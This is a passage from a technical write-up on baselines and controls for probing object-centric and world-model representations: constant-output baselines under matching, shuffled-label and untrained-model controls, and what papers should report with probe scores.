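With two coordinates, several constant outputs may be nearly equally good. For example, suppose two objects are placed at random in a square and matched on both coordinates. A constant pair of points that differ only horizontally gets an R² of 0.33 horizontally and 0 vertically, while a pair that differ along the diagonal gets 0.16 on each. The total error is almost the same, so a baseline found by training may score higher on one coordinate in one run and on the other in the next.

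Average precision on CLEVR is much harder to raise this way. The four attributes have 96 combinations, and if all were equally common, a probe that always output the same ten would have an average precision below 1%, even with no distance limit. The strict test is also somewhat less sensitive, because a probe can predict colour well and still score badly.

Another way to remove the credit from matched scores is to pair on one property and score another, such as pairing by position and reporting accuracy on colour. Mask matching goes further, because the pairs don't depend on the outputs at all. A further option is to replace the overall average ȳ in the R² formula with the average of the objects paired with each output. The best constant outputs then get 0, because each equals that average. However, this also gives less credit to a useful probe whose outputs have settled into roles such as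 "left" and "right".

### Where the baselines changed a conclusion

Dittadi and colleagues included constant-output baselines in their study of 250 frozen models. Each baseline is the best score a probe can reach if its outputs don't depend on the image.

For slots, one shared head produces every output, so a constant probe gives the same answer for every slot. The best constant answer is the mean for numerical properties and the most common class for categorical ones. In the examples above, this baseline gets an R² of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

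For the single vectors of the VAEs, the head can output ten different predictions as easily as ten identical ones. The researchers found the best constant outputs by gradient descent, repeated this with ten random seeds and showed the spread. Dittadi's doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022), describes the resulting baselines as often "remarkably higher" than the random-guessing baseline used for slots, though in some cases the two are about equal.

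The paper shows the baselines in its charts without listing their values, but the text describes their effect property by property:

| VAE results | Properties |
| --- | --- |
| Good, and significantly above the baseline | colour and size in CLEVR; colour in Tetrominoes |
| Often good, but with a considerable advantage from the baseline | both coordinates in CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes; scale in Multi-dSprites; colour in Shapestacks |

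Without the baselines, the second row would have looked like evidence that a single vector encodes the objects' positions. Tetrominoes scenes contain three objects, and the VAE probe had four outputs. By the formula above, if one coordinate alone decided the pairing and positions were uniform, constant outputs would explain at least half of the variation in that coordinate. The actual matching used all the properties together, so the true baseline for each coordinate may have been lower.

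Making one object unfamiliar hardly affected what slot probes predicted for the others. VAE probes showed a similar trend, but Dittadi and colleagues considered many of the VAE scores too close to the baseline for a definite conclusion. A score near the baseline can't fall much further, so the absence of a large drop is weak evidence that the unfamiliar object had little effect.

Slots usually beat the VAEs even though the VAEs had the higher baseline score, which strengthens the result. If the VAEs had won, their higher baseline would have made the result hard to interpret.

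When floors differ, it helps to compare each probe's remaining error with that of a constant output. Suppose one probe has a matched R² of 0.75 in scenes with five objects, and another has 0.60 in scenes with two. The probes leave errors of 0.25 and 0.40 times the variance, while the constant outputs leave 0.33 and 0.67. The first probe therefore makes 75% of the constant output's error and the second makes 60%, so the second has extracted more from its state despite its lower R².

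### Control runs under the same matching

The formula for the baseline assumes uniformly distributed positions and a simple cost. For real scenes, it is easier to measure the baseline with a control run that trains the same probe with the same loss on data from which it can't learn anything about the scene.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a control probe with shuffled labels as its baseline. The control has the same nonlinear architecture and train-test split of episodes as the main probes. Its input is the simulator's true state, but its targets are taken from the wrong moments. The researchers express each model's error as a percentage of the control's error, so 100% means that the model's state was no more useful than shuffled data. All the models share one control for each environment and variable, so their scores are on the same scale.

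Those probes each predict one fixed variable. For a set-valued probe, the program should shuffle whole lists of objects between scenes, because mixing individual objects would create impossible scenes, such as ones with two balls in the same place, and change how far apart the objects tend to be. The control should also use the same K, cost weights and presence threshold as the main run.

The test lists need shuffling as well as the training lists. For an ordinary probe it is enough to shuffle the training labels, which is what *RigidBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics in video generation models, describes. With loss matching on slots this can fail badly. Suppose each of two slots records its object's position x exactly, positions are uniform, and a linear head outputs 0.5 + a(x − 0.5). When the label lists come from other scenes, the expected squared error for the two objects together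 is

$$\frac{1}{6}+\frac{a^2}{6}-\frac{|a|}{9}.$$

The last term comes from the matching, which pairs the left-hand output with the left-hand object even in the wrong scene. The error is lowest at a = 1/3 or a = −1/3, not at 0. On shuffled test lists, either head has an R² of 0.11, which is the correct baseline for this probe. On the true test lists, the head with a = 1/3 gets an R² of 0.56, because its output moves in the right direction with every object, and the head with a = −1/3 gets −0.11. A reader might wrongly take the 0.56 as evidence that the probe had memorised its training data, or that the matching alone accounted for all of it.

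The example also shows that predicting the average answer is too low a baseline for slot probes. A shared head that always gives the same output gets an R² of 0, but a head given slots from the wrong scene gets 0.11 because its outputs differ from one another. Slot probes and mixed-vector probes therefore need separate controls.

Comparison with an untrained model shows how much of the score is due to the world model's training. The researcher initialises the same network at random, freezes it, and trains the same probe on its states. The score can be high, because a wide random network may preserve most of what is in the image. In a small experiment with two hidden coordinates, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that a linear probe decoded the coordinates from a wide enough random network as well as from the trained one. When the features were instead predicted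 from the coordinates, the coordinates explained nearly all the variation in the trained network's features but only about a fifth of it in the random network's.

*RigidBench* ran this control on Wan, a video generation model. A linear probe decoded position much better from Wan's states than from a random network's at most noise levels, though the random network came close at one level. With an MLP probe the difference shrank, especially for position. A large probe can therefore make trained and untrained states look alike, so it's worth running the untrained control with every probe size reported.

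The matching method also affects the control's score. An untrained slot model has meaningless masks, so it would score poorly under mask matching even if its slots contained a good deal of information. Running the control with loss matching avoids this problem.

A third control replaces the model's state with random numbers. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, use such a null encoder to test scores for whether each number in a state corresponds to one property. A common score of this kind, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the one-to-one pairing of numbers and properties with the highest correlations. When m random numbers are available and the test has n samples, the score that arises by chance is roughly

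$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}.$$

For the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's state, this is 0.32 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 10,000. As with constant outputs, the cause is that the program uses the answers to pick the best pairing. But it picks one pairing for the whole test set, so a larger test set solves the problem. A set-valued probe gets a new pairing in every scene, so (M − 1)/(M + 1) doesn't depend on the number of scenes.

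Wang and colleagues include a collapsed model in their comparison, which they trained without the term that spreads the states apart. Its estimated costs for the best and worst of a set of random plans differed by only about 0.5%. A matched probe on such a model should score close to the floor, although a linear probe with very large weights might still recover some information from tiny differences between states.

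### What to state with the score

*QASA* found no unified protocol for predicting object properties from slots. Many papers skip the task or compare against a single baseline, and they use different image networks and measures. *QASA* therefore retrained the probes for four earlier models, DINOSAUR, SPOT, AdaSlot and MetaSlot, under one set-up. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a two-room maze, recommends that papers state the protocol whenever they compare probe values, even across their own logs. It compared two encoders on the same 4,000 held-out frames and gave each one images in the pixel format it was trained with.

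For a set-valued probe, a reader needs at least the following:

- The matching rule in training and in scoring. This includes the properties in the cost, their weights and units, whether presence counts, and any overlap below which the program discards a pair.
- The number of outputs K, the range of object counts in the test scenes, and the share of objects that found a partner.
- The presence threshold and the set-size error.
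- How the score is averaged (over scenes or over objects), which average the R² formula uses, and each distance limit as a fraction of the scene's width.
- The constant-output or shuffled-label score for every property, and the untrained model's score, all under the same matching.
- The probe's size, the length of its training, and the number of seeds, with the spread and not just the best run.
- How the test scenes were separated from the training scenes. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so whole episodes should go to one side or the other.

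The choice of layer also belongs in the report. *RigidBench* probed Wan at 150 combinations of layer and noise level. The R² for position ranged from 0.709 to 0.926, depending on the probe type and whether the figure was the average or the best across all combinations. For linear velocity, one of the averages was −15.0. R² has no lower limit, so a few very bad fits can dominate an average.

Publishing the probe's raw outputs along with the true object lists would settle many of these questions with less work, because anyone could then apply a different matching rule, threshold or baseline without retraining the probe. For 2,000 test scenes, with ten outputs per scene and six numbers per output, the raw outputs would be 120,000 numbers, or about a megabyte.
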